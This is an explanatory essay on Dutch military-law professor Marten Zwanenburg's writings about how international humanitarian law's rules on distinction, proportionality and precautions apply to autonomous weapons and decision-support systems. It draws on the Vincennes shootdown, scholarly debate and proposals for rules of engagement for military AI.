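# Marten Zwanenburg on international humanitarian law and autonomous weapons

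## Who is Marten Zwanenburg, and which rules are at issue?

Marten Zwanenburg, born in Utrecht in 1972, is a Dutch professor of military law who spent almost two decades as a government lawyer before taking his current chair. A small part of his work concerns autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Lawyers disagree about whether armed forces can use such weapons and still follow rules that states wrote for human commanders, and about what those commanders would have to do to comply.

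Zwanenburg joined the legal department of the Dutch defence ministry as a senior adviser in 2002 and received his doctorate from Leiden University in 2004. He moved to the foreign ministry as legal counsel in 2014. In 2019, while he was still there, the Netherlands Defence Academy, which trains the country's officers, made him a professor. His sponsored chair at the University of Amsterdam dates from 1 September 2021, according to the university's register of professors. The sponsor is the defence ministry, which the university credited with helping to establish the chair when it announced his appointment. That tie is relevant when weighing what he writes about armed forces. His years in government probably explain the practical focus of his work, much of which deals with the orders, advice and data that soldiers handle.

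In that announcement, the university listed his research topics as military operations in space, the use of biometrics (such as fingerprints and voice recognition) by armed forces, and human rights law in operations abroad. It did not list autonomous weapons.

### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, protects people who take no part in the fighting or have stopped taking part, and restricts the weapons and methods that the parties to a conflict may use. A different body of law governs whether a state may go to war. IHL applies only during armed conflict, whereas human rights law also applies in peacetime, as Zwanenburg, Boddens Hosang and Wijngaards explained in *Humans, Agents and International Humanitarian Law* (2005). The main IHL treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the two Additional Protocols of 1977.

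The most relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, which covers international armed conflicts. The United States never became a party, but some of the Protocol's rules also bind states as customary international law. Van de Put and Zwanenburg (2024) write in *The 'Technology War' and International Law* that the Protocol's definition of a military objective is one of these rules.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in its casebook that an attack must satisfy three cardinal rules to be lawful, and it treats distinction as the cornerstone of international humanitarian law. Distinction, which Zwanenburg and his 2005 co-authors call "discrimination", is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 of the Protocol states the duty in general terms, and Article 51 applies it to people. Attackers may not target civilians, except while those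 civilians take a direct part in hostilities. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to presume that he is. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action", and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would, in the circumstances at the time, bring "a definite military advantage". A bridge that meets this test can stop meeting it when the front moves. Zwanenburg and colleagues note that the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol excludes advantages that are merely potential or indeterminate, and that many states exclude targets far removed from the fighting. The United States reads the definition more broadly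 and includes "war-sustaining" objects; the usual example is oil whose sale pays for the war. Two allies can therefore disagree about whether the same refinery is a military objective, even when no autonomous weapon is involved.

Proportionality deals with the harm that an attack on a lawful target does to civilians nearby. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attack that kills no one may still have been unlawful if the attacker expected it to kill many civilians for little military gain. Civilian deaths do not by themselves make an attack unlawful, and the treaty does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

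Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimize civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Anyone able to cancel or suspend an attack must do so once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

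An invented case shows how the rules fit together. A commander hears that the enemy is storing artillery shells in a warehouse at the edge of a town, across the road from a bakery with a family living above it. His weapons have already passed a legal review, so he can start by assessing the target.

1. He asks whether the warehouse is a military objective. A warehouse is ordinarily a civilian object, but storing shells is a use that contributes to military action, and destroying them before tomorrow's assault would bring a definite advantage. If the enemy moved the shells out last week, the answer is no and the matter ends there.
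2. He verifies. The report is two days old, so he sends a drone to see whether army trucks are still loading.
3. He looks for a way to spare the bakery. The staff arrive at four in the morning, so he plans the strike for midnight, with a smaller bomb. He considers a warning, but a warning would give the enemy time to drive the shells away, and he may conclude that circumstances do not permit one.
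4. He weighs what is left. Shells explode when a bomb hits them, so the family above the bakery is still in danger. He must judge whether the harm he expects to them would be excessive next to the advantage of silencing those guns. If it would be, he may not attack.
5. He keeps watching. If the drone shows people from the town sheltering in the warehouse at ten to midnight, he has to suspend the attack and do the weighing again.

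Zwanenburg and colleagues point out that an attacker weighs civilian loss against military advantage only after establishing that the target is a valid military objective. Aiming at a civilian bakery is therefore unlawful, however great the advantage. The duty to take precautions applies throughout, from the first report to the moment of impact.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

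In the warehouse case, the attacker knows which building he is about to hit and when, but someone using an autonomous weapon system may not. States have not agreed on a definition of these weapons. The most useful one here comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can find and choose its own targets and use force against them without human intervention. Such a weapon carries target profiles, sets of technical indicators that its sensors and software can recognize, and it strikes when something in its surroundings matches one of them. The user therefore decides to use force earlier than with an ordinary weapon, based on assumptions about what the scene will look like later. Boulanin and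 colleagues add that the people who configure and launch the weapon will not necessarily know the exact target, place or time of the strike. A commander therefore has to do much of the checking in the warehouse case before launch, when nobody has yet found the targets.

Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming missiles and rockets, is an example in use today. Jonathan Kwik, who later wrote a policy brief with Zwanenburg, cited it in an interview for the University of Amsterdam's *Upgrade of the military handbook* (2024) to show how far AI had already come on the battlefield. He said people cannot do this work by hand because only computers react fast enough. Whether Iron Dome counts as an autonomous weapon system depends on how its crew runs it and on whose definition one uses. It meets the definition of Boulanin and colleagues when the crew lets it choose and engage rockets without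 approving each shot. Two bodies that advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law, the AIV and CAVV (2021), reserved the term "fully autonomous" for systems that select and engage targets with no human involvement. They classed systems that keep some degree of human control as semi-autonomous, which would arguably include an Iron Dome battery whose crew can step in.

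The choice of definition affects what people conclude about the law. The German research institute GIGA (2026) holds that autonomous weapon systems are operating in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan and cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban areas. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues instead that critics define the weapons too broadly and misunderstand what distinction requires. The dispute is partly about battlefield facts, but surely also about which machines each side has in mind. A missile interceptor over open country and a drone searching for fighters in a city pose very different problems for the rule on distinction.

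A decision-support system only gathers information or proposes targets, and a human decides whether to attack. Van de Put and Zwanenburg give an example from Ukraine, though they do not use the term. A Ukrainian company adapted its commercial transcription and translation service to process intercepted Russian communications and highlight what they contained about Ukrainian forces. The software does not fire weapons, but it can still shape an attack, since an officer who reads only the highlighted lines will base the decision on them.

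Zwanenburg's first paper on the subject uses the word "agent" for both kinds of system, meaning software or a robot that acts with some independence from its human operators. Zwanenburg and colleagues distinguish agents that provide information, agents that help a commander make plans and decisions, and agents that carry out actions, including firing weapons. Only an agent that fires weapons on its own is an autonomous weapon system as the term is used here, and the others are decision support. They say that one agent may combine several roles, as the Aegis combat system did on the American warship Vincennes. It filtered what the crew saw on their screens and could also engage targets, with a degree of autonomy that the crew could adjust according to the threat.

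### His work on the subject

Zwanenburg has written a good deal about the law of attacks without referring to machines. The University of Amsterdam's list of his work includes an article with S. Benabbass on the duty to warn (2024) and a review of a book on proportionality (2022). The list includes few publications on autonomous weapons, and all his publications that discuss them have at least one co-author.

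Zwanenburg's writing on the subject begins with a nine-page paper from 2005, which he presented with Hans Boddens Hosang and Niek Wijngaards at a workshop on law and electronic agents. He and Boddens Hosang then worked in the defence ministry's legal directorate, and Wijngaards was a researcher at the technology company Thales. Boddens Hosang later became the ministry's deputy director of legal affairs and wrote his own chapter on how rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how armed forces may use force, might apply to autonomous weapons. The 2005 paper is the only one of Zwanenburg's publications that is entirely about machines and targeting. Its test case is the Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and it gives at least as much space to software that filters information as to machines that attack by themselves.

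Judging by his list of publications, he did not return to the theme in public for seventeen years. In 2022 he published an article under his own name on military legal advisers in targeting, which bears on who checks an attack, though no new technology appears in its title. On 14 December of that year he gave his inaugural lecture in Amsterdam, "Athene's Algoritmes" (Athena's algorithms), on the law of military operations in the light of technological change. No printed text of the lecture appears to be public, but in an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2022) he said that it dealt with space technology, artificial intelligence and biometrics. The interview is the best source for his own views on new military technology in general, but its examples are satellites, blinding lasers, cluster munitions and captured astronauts, and he does not mention autonomous weapons.

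He also sat on the organizing committee of the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023), a meeting in The Hague on law, ethics and military AI. In March 2024 he spoke at the Minerva student society in Leiden on AI in international relations and armed conflict. Only the title of that talk is public, so the talk can't be used as evidence of his views.

The chapter Zwanenburg wrote with Steven van de Put, an air force captain and legal adviser who teaches at the Defence Academy, also came out in 2024. The seventeen-page chapter is about how international law can keep up with the technologies used in Ukraine, from hypersonic missiles to cyber operations, and covers autonomous weapons in part of one paragraph.

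In November 2024 Zwanenburg convened a closed workshop with Kwik and Bérénice Boutin, both of the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. The institute planned for fifteen invited experts to work out what rules of engagement for military AI might look like. *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence*, a 32-page policy brief by Kwik, Zwanenburg, C. Took and J. Aarts, followed in February 2025. It concerns military AI as a whole, of which autonomous weapons are one part, and reports the workshop experts' conclusions. Its recommendations are therefore weaker evidence of Zwanenburg's own views than the interview is.

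The latest item is a talk at West Point, the American military academy, on 5 November 2025. The University of Amsterdam says it was about the legal challenges that arise when states share data to train and test military AI. Again, only the title is public.

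## Can a machine apply distinction, proportionality and precautions?

In 2005 Zwanenburg and colleagues doubted that a machine could apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, at least if it worked from criteria fixed in advance. They reached this view through a thought experiment based on the case of the Vincennes. They imagined the ship with far more agent technology on board, and asked what would have happened and whether the result would be acceptable under IHL.

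They began by contrasting war with commerce. If a software agent buys the wrong book, its owner can usually void the contract or return it, but nobody can undo a missile strike. To work out where things might go wrong, they distinguished three roles an agent can play: providing information, supporting decisions and carrying out actions. In the first role, it filters and merges data for a commander who has too much of it and too little time, much as a shopping agent finds a consumer the best price. In 2005, human operators still flew unmanned combat aircraft by remote control, but the authors expected the next generation to be fully autonomous.

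### What went wrong on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 an American cruiser was in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping from the war between Iran and Iraq. It was fighting Iranian speedboats when an aircraft flew towards it. The crew mistook the aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them and shot it down. It was Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all of the roughly 290 people on board died.

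The way the ship's Aegis combat system presented information was part of the problem. The main displays showed each contact and its track, but operators had to call up a separate screen for altitude or speed, and that screen did not show how fast the figures were changing. Operators had to calculate for themselves, in the middle of a battle, whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

The identification sensor made things worse. It picked up the signals that aircraft send to identify themselves, which differ between military and civilian aircraft, but only from an area, or "gate", that an operator set by hand. Until someone reset the gate, the system kept relaying signals from the old position. The gate was still on the runway at Bandar Abbas, where a real F-14 was sending a military signal, and the crew attributed that signal to the airliner. Zwanenburg and colleagues call this one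 of the main causes of the mistake.

The crew also expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit that expectation, which investigators called "scenario fulfillment". *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) quotes the official report's conclusion that stress and "unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". Aegis's designers built it for the open ocean, where they did not expect civilians to stray into a battle.

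### The argument against fixed criteria

Zwanenburg and colleagues do not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The information that separates a civilian object from a military target varies with the circumstances. An identification signal may be enough to recognize an ordinary airliner, whereas speed and angle of approach may reveal more about a hijacked one.
2. The target must first be a valid military objective. For a telephone network that serves both an army and a town, this already requires an estimate of what the network contributes to the fighting at that moment.
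3. The attacker then compares the expected civilian loss with the expected military advantage. It is not enough to say that killing a few civilians is better than killing many.
4. Targeting decisions therefore depend on the case and its surroundings, and criteria laid down beforehand may fail to settle them.

The authors conclude cautiously that such decisions "may defy resolution" by agents that apply "blanket" criteria. They were not arguing for a ban, and they also accept that nobody can run a complex weapons platform in modern battle without extensive automation.

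An example from Schmitt and Thurnher, two professors at the US Naval War College, shows why counting lives is not enough to judge proportionality. An attacker plans to bomb an enemy command post and expects to kill five civilians. Early in the war, the post is directing an offensive, and destroying the post might halt the offensive. Months later, the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat, and the post commands very little. The building and the expected number of deaths are the same, but the first attack may be lawful and the second excessive. A program with the rule "accept up to five civilian deaths for a command post" would approve both.

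The hardest case in the 2005 paper is whether Aegis would have engaged the aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001, and how it would have weighed the passengers' lives against lives on the ground and a possible military objective. The case illustrates the first premise well. A rule never to fire on an aircraft identified as a civilian airliner protects passengers on an ordinary day but would have ruled out shooting down the hijacked aircraft.

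The September 11 example works less well for IHL. IHL applies only in an armed conflict, and the authors acknowledge that the term has no single authoritative definition. It is at least doubtful that an armed conflict was under way before the first aircraft struck. If none was, human rights law and American domestic law would have governed the decision to shoot down the aircraft. Even if IHL did apply, its proportionality rule fits the case awkwardly, because it compares civilian harm with *military* advantage. Protecting the Pentagon would surely count as a military advantage, but protecting office workers in the World Trade Center is much harder to describe that way, even though many more lives were at stake there. The authors raise this question but leave it open.

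### Would the machine have held its fire?

In their 2005 paper, Zwanenburg and colleagues concede that Aegis in autonomous mode might not have fired on flight 655, because the system had information that its operators missed. Schmitt and Thurnher, writing eight years later, give this point much more weight. They note that the ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, while the crew believed it was descending. They also cite a case from 1994, when American fighter pilots over northern Iraq made a close visual pass of two American Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. This example of mistaken visual identification contrasts with an earlier article by Schmitt, cited in the 2005 paper, on the advantages of having real "eyes on target".

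The concession does only limited damage to the 2005 argument about blanket criteria, because that argument mostly concerns the legal meaning of facts. A machine that measures altitude will usually determine more accurately than a frightened crew whether an aircraft is climbing, but it could be better at establishing such facts without being any better at determining what they mean in law.

The concession may also be too generous. An autonomous Aegis would have detected that the airliner was climbing, but with the gate in the wrong place it would presumably have received the F-14's signal too. Whether it fired would then have depended on which evidence its engineers had programmed it to give more weight. This is an inference from the paper's account of the sensor, but it suggests that automation would not have removed the problem of preset criteria.

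A bigger difficulty is that the paper predates the systems most people now have in mind. "Pre-determined" criteria suggest rules that a programmer writes down, whereas a machine-learning system derives its own from examples. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal scholar who defended a thesis on military AI in March 2026, gives a well-known illustration in the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026). A classifier was very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of dogs, but only because it detected snow in the background. Nobody had chosen snow as a criterion, but it was still a blanket criterion, and it would fail for wolves photographed in summer. If training ends before the weapon goes into use, the 2005 argument still applies, perhaps with more force, since the people who launch the weapon may not know its criteria.

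Proportionality is also hard to learn from examples, because the examples need right answers. In a 2022 review of *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, by Amichai Cohen and David Zlotogorski, Zwanenburg drew attention to research in which legal experts and military officers did not come reasonably close to agreeing on how many civilian lives an attacker might risk in given scenarios. The review does not discuss training software, but it seems to follow that a developer would have to decide whose answers to use.

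The argument would not apply to a system that could take in the state of a whole campaign and reason about a command post's value on a given day, because such a system would not be applying blanket criteria. Objections to it would need other grounds, such as that its users could not predict what it would do.

### Letting a human set the limit

Schmitt and Thurnher agree that military advantage depends on context. In 2013, they thought it unlikely that machines would soon make robust assessments of it on their own. They propose that a human do the weighing beforehand and give the machine the result.

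Armed forces already estimate civilian casualties from a weapon's precision, its blast, the likelihood that people are in nearby buildings and what those buildings are made of, among other factors. A machine could do this calculation. The commander would set a limit for each type of target, such as one civilian death for one enemy tank, which the authors think would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The limit has to be either very conservative or adjustable. A commander does not launch a weapon with a fixed limit of one if even one death would be too many at that stage of the war. The authors would treat doubt about a target similarly. A sensor reading that suggests a child would lower the probability that the target is a combatant, a visible weapon would raise it, and the system would not fire if the doubt exceeded a set level.

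A low limit answers much of the 2005 objection well, because the machine would err mostly by not firing. But it only works if the machine can tell how many civilians are nearby, and while the commander's understanding of the war remains accurate. If the enemy front collapses an hour after launch, one civilian death per tank may already be excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that operators could update the limit remotely, and that later systems might adjust it themselves, for example by accepting more civilian harm for a concentration of tanks than for a single one. Self-adjustment brings back the original difficulty, because someone still has to decide in advance which features of a scene justify more civilian deaths.

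### Is distinction a test for weapons at all?

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in reply to the critics in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that distinction governs attacks and binds the people who carry them out. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and the law does not require it to. Schmitt and Thurnher had made a similar point about the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991, which could lawfully be used against troops in open desert but not fired towards cities. On this view, a weapon that cannot recognize civilians may still be lawful where there are none, provided that something confines it to such areas.

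Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, whose staff includes five to ten civilians. He stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, whom it recognizes by their uniforms, and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the drone is lawful and that the attacker must normally prefer it, since it does less harm.

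One objection is that the bomb kills cleaners because they are near a target, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that the drone merely executes a process, and that the attacker is the person who launched it, who aimed at the command centre. This is persuasive if the building is the only target, but less so if each person the drone selects is a target too, because the duty to verify and the presumption of civilian status would then apply to every one of them. Wood also accepts in a note that attackers may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, and that autonomous weapons therefore need some way of sparing people who can no longer fight, or must be deployed in a way that ensures they are spared. He does not say how the drone in his example, which he expects to kill every soldier in the building, would meet this requirement.

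Wood's argument is stronger for weapons that attack equipment. Recognizing a tank is fairly simple, and an operator who knows that his anti-tank weapon may confuse tanks with heavy construction vehicles can keep it away from building sites. Wood is less convincing when he writes that military aircraft are easy to tell apart because they fly much faster than airliners and carry identification tags, since the identification signal that the crew of the Vincennes received came from the wrong aircraft.

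Still, Wood disagrees with the 2005 paper less than it may seem. He is answering people who say that autonomous weapons cannot comply with distinction, a stronger claim than Zwanenburg and colleagues made. But they sometimes treat software agents as if they were participants in war. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians, at a minimum by carrying their arms openly, which Zwanenburg and colleagues note that software cannot do. They suggest running military agents only on computers with designated military internet addresses, but admit that agents which move between computers would need another solution. If Wood is right that the law binds people and not their equipment, this problem largely disappears.

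Zwanenburg and his co-authors worry that a civilian expert who maintains the computers behind a commander's communications agent might lose protection from attack under a broad reading of "direct part in hostilities". Networks that carry both civilian and military agents could also become military objectives. Better sensors would not solve these problems, because they have little to do with how well a machine recognizes its targets.

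### Precautions

The 2005 paper does not name or analyse precautions in attack. Schmitt and Thurnher do, and they regard the duty to choose the least harmful weapon as the key to the controversy. An attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would be as likely to succeed, would harm civilians less and would not put its operator at significant risk. The same duty can favour autonomous weapons when they are more precise, so a ban might leave civilians worse off. The duty to verify targets requires the attacker to use all the weapon's relevant sensors and, where feasible, outside help, such as a reconnaissance drone that first narrows down the enemy's location.

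Zwanenburg and S. Benabbass have since written about one precaution, the duty to warn civilians, in *The Interaction between the Obligation to Warn and other Rules of IHL* (2024). The article examines warnings that conflict with other rules, for instance because they spread terror or serve as a ruse. It concludes that whether a warning fulfils the duty or violates IHL may depend on the intention behind it. The article is not about autonomous weapons, so what follows is inference. A machine can broadcast a warning, but a court would have to examine the intentions of the people who programmed or launched the machine. In practice, a commander who does not know which building the weapon will strike, or when, can hardly give the residents an effective warning. He could warn the whole district, but that might frighten or displace far more people than the attack would endanger.

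In his 2022 review, Zwanenburg largely agrees with Cohen and Zlotogorski that armed forces should deal with the vagueness of proportionality mainly through procedures, including the precautions they take before an attack. He adds that procedures help ensure that soldiers consider everything they should without having to master complex legal debates. But he warns against relying on procedures alone, because whoever drafts them has to take positions on what the law means.

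This is more favorable to rules made in advance than the 2005 paper was, but the two are compatible, because an officer following a procedure still has to reach his own answer, which a blanket criterion would settle for him. Applying his warning to autonomous weapons is again an inference, but it suggests that engineers who write a casualty limit into software are interpreting the law, even if they don't think of it that way.

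### How well do machines identify targets?

Both sides are more confident than the evidence warrants. Wood says that machines can already recognize enemy uniforms, but the two works he cites for this date from 2016 and 2020, and he gives no error rates from combat. GIGA, by contrast, has doubts about the systems now in use in urban areas. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) defends the prediction that fighting with machines will "eventually" be more humane than using human soldiers. It also quotes a critic, Bo, who calls the claimed superior accuracy of autonomous weapons "a dubious proposition" in light of how AI-enabled targeting has worked in current conflicts. The prediction could still be right even if Bo is right about today's systems.

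Woodcock doubts that accuracy rates can settle whether machines can apply these rules. She told the University of Amsterdam that such a rate only indicates how a system performs in a test environment, and that war is messier. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. The university's article gives the example of an AI system that is more likely to identify a middle-aged man on a road as a target than a woman on the same road. In a chapter summarized in the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), Woodcock and Klaudia Klonowska criticize asking whether humans or machines perform better. They argue that people and machines work together in practice, and that the combination changes how armed forces choose targets.

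Zwanenburg was one of Woodcock's two thesis supervisors, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Mens-machine-interacties in machine learning* (2026), though that does not show that he shares her conclusions. Her thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), is about decision-support systems. One of its concerns is that machine learning brings quantification into legal standards that call for qualitative judgment, which applies to autonomous weapons too.

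Woodcock's most worrying point is that an opaque system's errors may come to count as reasonable. Hitting the wrong target is not necessarily unlawful if the attacker acted reasonably on the information available, and a commander often cannot foresee when such a system will go wrong. Yet the system repeats its errors wherever the same conditions occur. Schmitt and Thurnher want to hold machines to the standard of a reasonable human attacker, but if Woodcock is right, that standard could become easier to meet without the machines improving.

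## What remains of the commander's judgment, and who answers for an unlawful attack?

A commander must decide on the basis of all the information available to him at the time, and a court that later judges him must disregard whatever came to light afterwards. Zwanenburg and colleagues started from this standard in 2005. It suits people who decide amid the uncertainty of war, but it also makes the lawfulness of a strike depend on what the commander could know, which software changes.

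They saw two consequences. First, courts excuse mistakes partly because they assume the commander could not have found out more, so as that assumption weakens, fewer mistakes can be excused. An officer who shells a farmhouse on a two-day-old report may have an excuse that an officer with live drone pictures of it lacks. Second, commanders come to rely on information that an agent has already filtered, and the filter may remove something that matters under IHL. Some filtering is unavoidable, since Aegis could track hundreds of contacts at once and full details on each would have overwhelmed the crew of the Vincennes.

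Together, these points make it hard to say what "available" means, and the authors do not address this problem. If it covers everything in the system's memory, a commander answers for data that nobody could have read in time. Limiting it to what was on the screen would let him blame a bad filter and give his army less reason to buy a better one. He should probably be expected to know what a reasonable commander would have called up in the minutes he had, which depends on how well he understands his software.

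Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will gradually weaken as states accept less human judgment and treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment. This is the opposite of what the 2005 authors expected. Both could happen. A commander with more data has fewer excuses in principle, but courts may also, as Woodcock fears, come to accept a system's errors as reasonable.

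Filters have become far more capable since 2005. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir that merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Palantir says that users can write their own rules for automatic alerts and question the system in plain English. That is an improvement on Aegis, whose crew could not change the designers' choices, but someone still has to think of asking for an alert about civilians.

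### Allies who share a filter

In a coalition, one agent may filter information for commanders of several nationalities whose states have accepted different treaties. Zwanenburg and colleagues thought this especially important because some principles of IHL appear only in Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified, while the technology in a multinational operation would most likely be American. They give no example, but the dispute over "war-sustaining" objects is one. Suppose American developers build the broader reading of "military objective" into a targeting database, which then marks a refinery as one. A Dutch commander would see a red symbol on a map, with no indication that his own government might reject the legal theory behind it.

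The problem has since become practical. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that an Australian commander answers to Australian law, not to a coalition partner's targeting standard. It describes the commander as responsible for AI-derived target recommendations that he neither built nor reviewed, with ninety seconds to decide. According to the article, Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard yet.

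Zwanenburg found much the same difficulty among human beings. His article *The role of military legal advisers in targeting* (2022) draws on the experience of Dutch lawyers in the NATO-led force in Afghanistan and the coalition against Islamic State. He concludes that Dutch legal advisers, like those in other armed forces, advise the commander, who makes the decision, although better communications have brought advisers closer to the moment of decision. Dutch advisers normally work in multinational operations, which causes two problems. Allies have different legal obligations and interpret shared ones differently, and an adviser may have to rely on another state's intelligence without knowing how far to trust it.

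The comparison with software is a fairly direct inference. A Dutch adviser who doubts an ally's report can ring the officer who sent it and ask how he knows. If the ally refuses to say, the adviser knows that something is missing, whereas an incomplete display doesn't show that anything has been left out. Zwanenburg also writes that advisers need to know the means available to their commander, so they now seem to need to know what the commander's software leaves out.

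### Rules of engagement for AI

Orders can give a commander back some control over machines he does not fully understand. When the Asser Institute announced the November 2024 workshop, it argued that short instructions might help such users more than a long technical description would. Higher authorities could also use rules of engagement to forbid particular uses of a system. They might do so because it was untested in those conditions and could strike indiscriminately, because operators under pressure would start to follow it blindly, or because heavy reliance on it would turn the public against the operation.

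According to the Asser Institute's *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence* (2024), the fifteen experts were to include soldiers, technical specialists and researchers from several countries, who would draft rules for a hypothetical case. The institute's resulting policy brief reports on whether traditional numbered rules of engagement could carry instructions specific to AI, and how the authorities who issue such orders would turn complex technical matters into something soldiers can act on.

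Numbered rules come from catalogues such as NATO's compendium of sample rules, which has blanks for the details of an operation, as Boddens Hosang explains in his chapter on the subject. The experts agreed that rules of engagement remain fundamental, but that AI is so complex and unpredictable that it may need flexible directives written for the context. An invented example suggests why. The rule "Use of [weapon] in [area] is authorized" has blanks for a name and a location, but no obvious place to state that the weapon recognizes trucks well in daylight and poorly in rain, and has never been exposed to snow.

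The experts therefore recommended that drafters choose among the various kinds of military order when writing AI-specific directives. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* adds that effective control requires thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing training for operators.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) describes more concretely what such an order could contain. Its "advance control directive" would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the commander's goals, the missions he authorizes and the risks he will accept. It would also say which functions are the manufacturer's responsibility and which are the commander's, and require records for review after the action.

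Tobias Vestner, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, was more optimistic about rules of engagement in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published just over two months before the workshop. He thinks they suit AI because they combine political, military and legal considerations, can be specific to one mission, and can change as it unfolds. They could confine a system to a zone or a list of tasks, set times when someone must check it, and say when an operator must consult a lawyer or a superior. They could also require a new legal review if an algorithm develops new features.

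Vestner and the workshop experts disagree less than it seems. Vestner allows rules of engagement to take many forms and expects targeting and tactical directives to work alongside them, whereas the experts were asking about numbered rules. Neither approach helps much if nobody notices that the system is in a situation it wasn't tested for.

Boddens Hosang, Zwanenburg's co-author from 2005, holds that the classic concept can accommodate autonomous weapons, but that armed forces may eventually have to move from rules for operators to rules for specific weapons. At present, even detailed directives regulate a weapon's use or effects and leave its operation to training. For example, a directive might forbid artillery fire unless an observer can see the target, which is stricter than the law requires. The equivalent for an autonomous weapon could be a ban on launching it unless a drone has watched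 the area for the past hour. A rule about what the weapon does after launch is harder to implement, because an engineer has to translate it into settings and decide what its words mean.

### The last human decision

Mark Roorda (2015) thinks that people who worry about the commander's judgment are focusing on the wrong moment. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, he follows an attack from the political council that approves broad sets of targets, through the staff who select and check particular targets and match weapons to them, to the unit that plans the mission. The process includes a "central decision", after which humans can no longer influence the violent effects. This decision comes at launch for a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, but for a cruise missile that its operators can reprogram in flight, it comes when reprogramming is no longer feasible.

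Whoever makes that decision must be satisfied that the effects will be lawful. He needs to know the situation, how the weapon will probably behave, what could change before it strikes, how good his intelligence is, and what the rules require. If he is in doubt, he can shrink the area, shorten the mission, drop target types that resemble civilian objects, or call the attack off. Roorda acknowledges the paradox that a commander may restrict a more sophisticated weapon more tightly because he understands it less, even though it can cope with more situations.

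This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons remove humans from targeting altogether. It is weaker as an account of control, because a human makes the last decision with every weapon, even when the user has no idea what it will hit. Roorda more or less accepts this when he writes that the real question is how well the person assessed the implications. A commander can assess them well for an attack on tanks in open desert over the next twenty minutes, but he would be guessing if the weapon were to operate for a week in a populated district, and on Roorda's own account he ought not to launch it.

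Dan Saxon wants humans involved later than that. In his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), he argues that people must decide whenever humanity and military necessity conflict, because handing such value-laden reasoning to machines damages human dignity. He would require weapons designed so that humans and machines work on these decisions together. He also observes that the treaties presuppose human decision-makers. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, for example, refers to "any commander who is aware" of breaches by his subordinates. This is weak evidence that the law requires human decision-makers, because the drafters in 1977 could hardly have had any other kind in mind.

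Saxon exempts two activities, and both exemptions are doubtful. The first is gathering and merging information, where the 2005 paper warned that something legally important could be lost before a human saw it. The second is close-quarters combat, which Saxon exempts because it calls for automatic and instinctive behaviour. But enemies also surrender at close quarters, and a soldier has to notice when they do.

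Decision-support systems formally satisfy a demand for human decisions, since a person approves every strike. In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Dutch government's advisers on international law, Boutin (2021) doubts that this approval is always meaningful. If software has picked a target from millions of data points in a split second, the soldier can check little in the time he has, and operators tend to trust such systems too much. Wood and colleagues add that the way a system frames the options can undermine careful judgment and may worsen people's bias towards acting. In the chapter that the Asser Institute summarized, Klonowska and Woodcock point out that claims about AI's superior speed and certainty also help states justify large investments.

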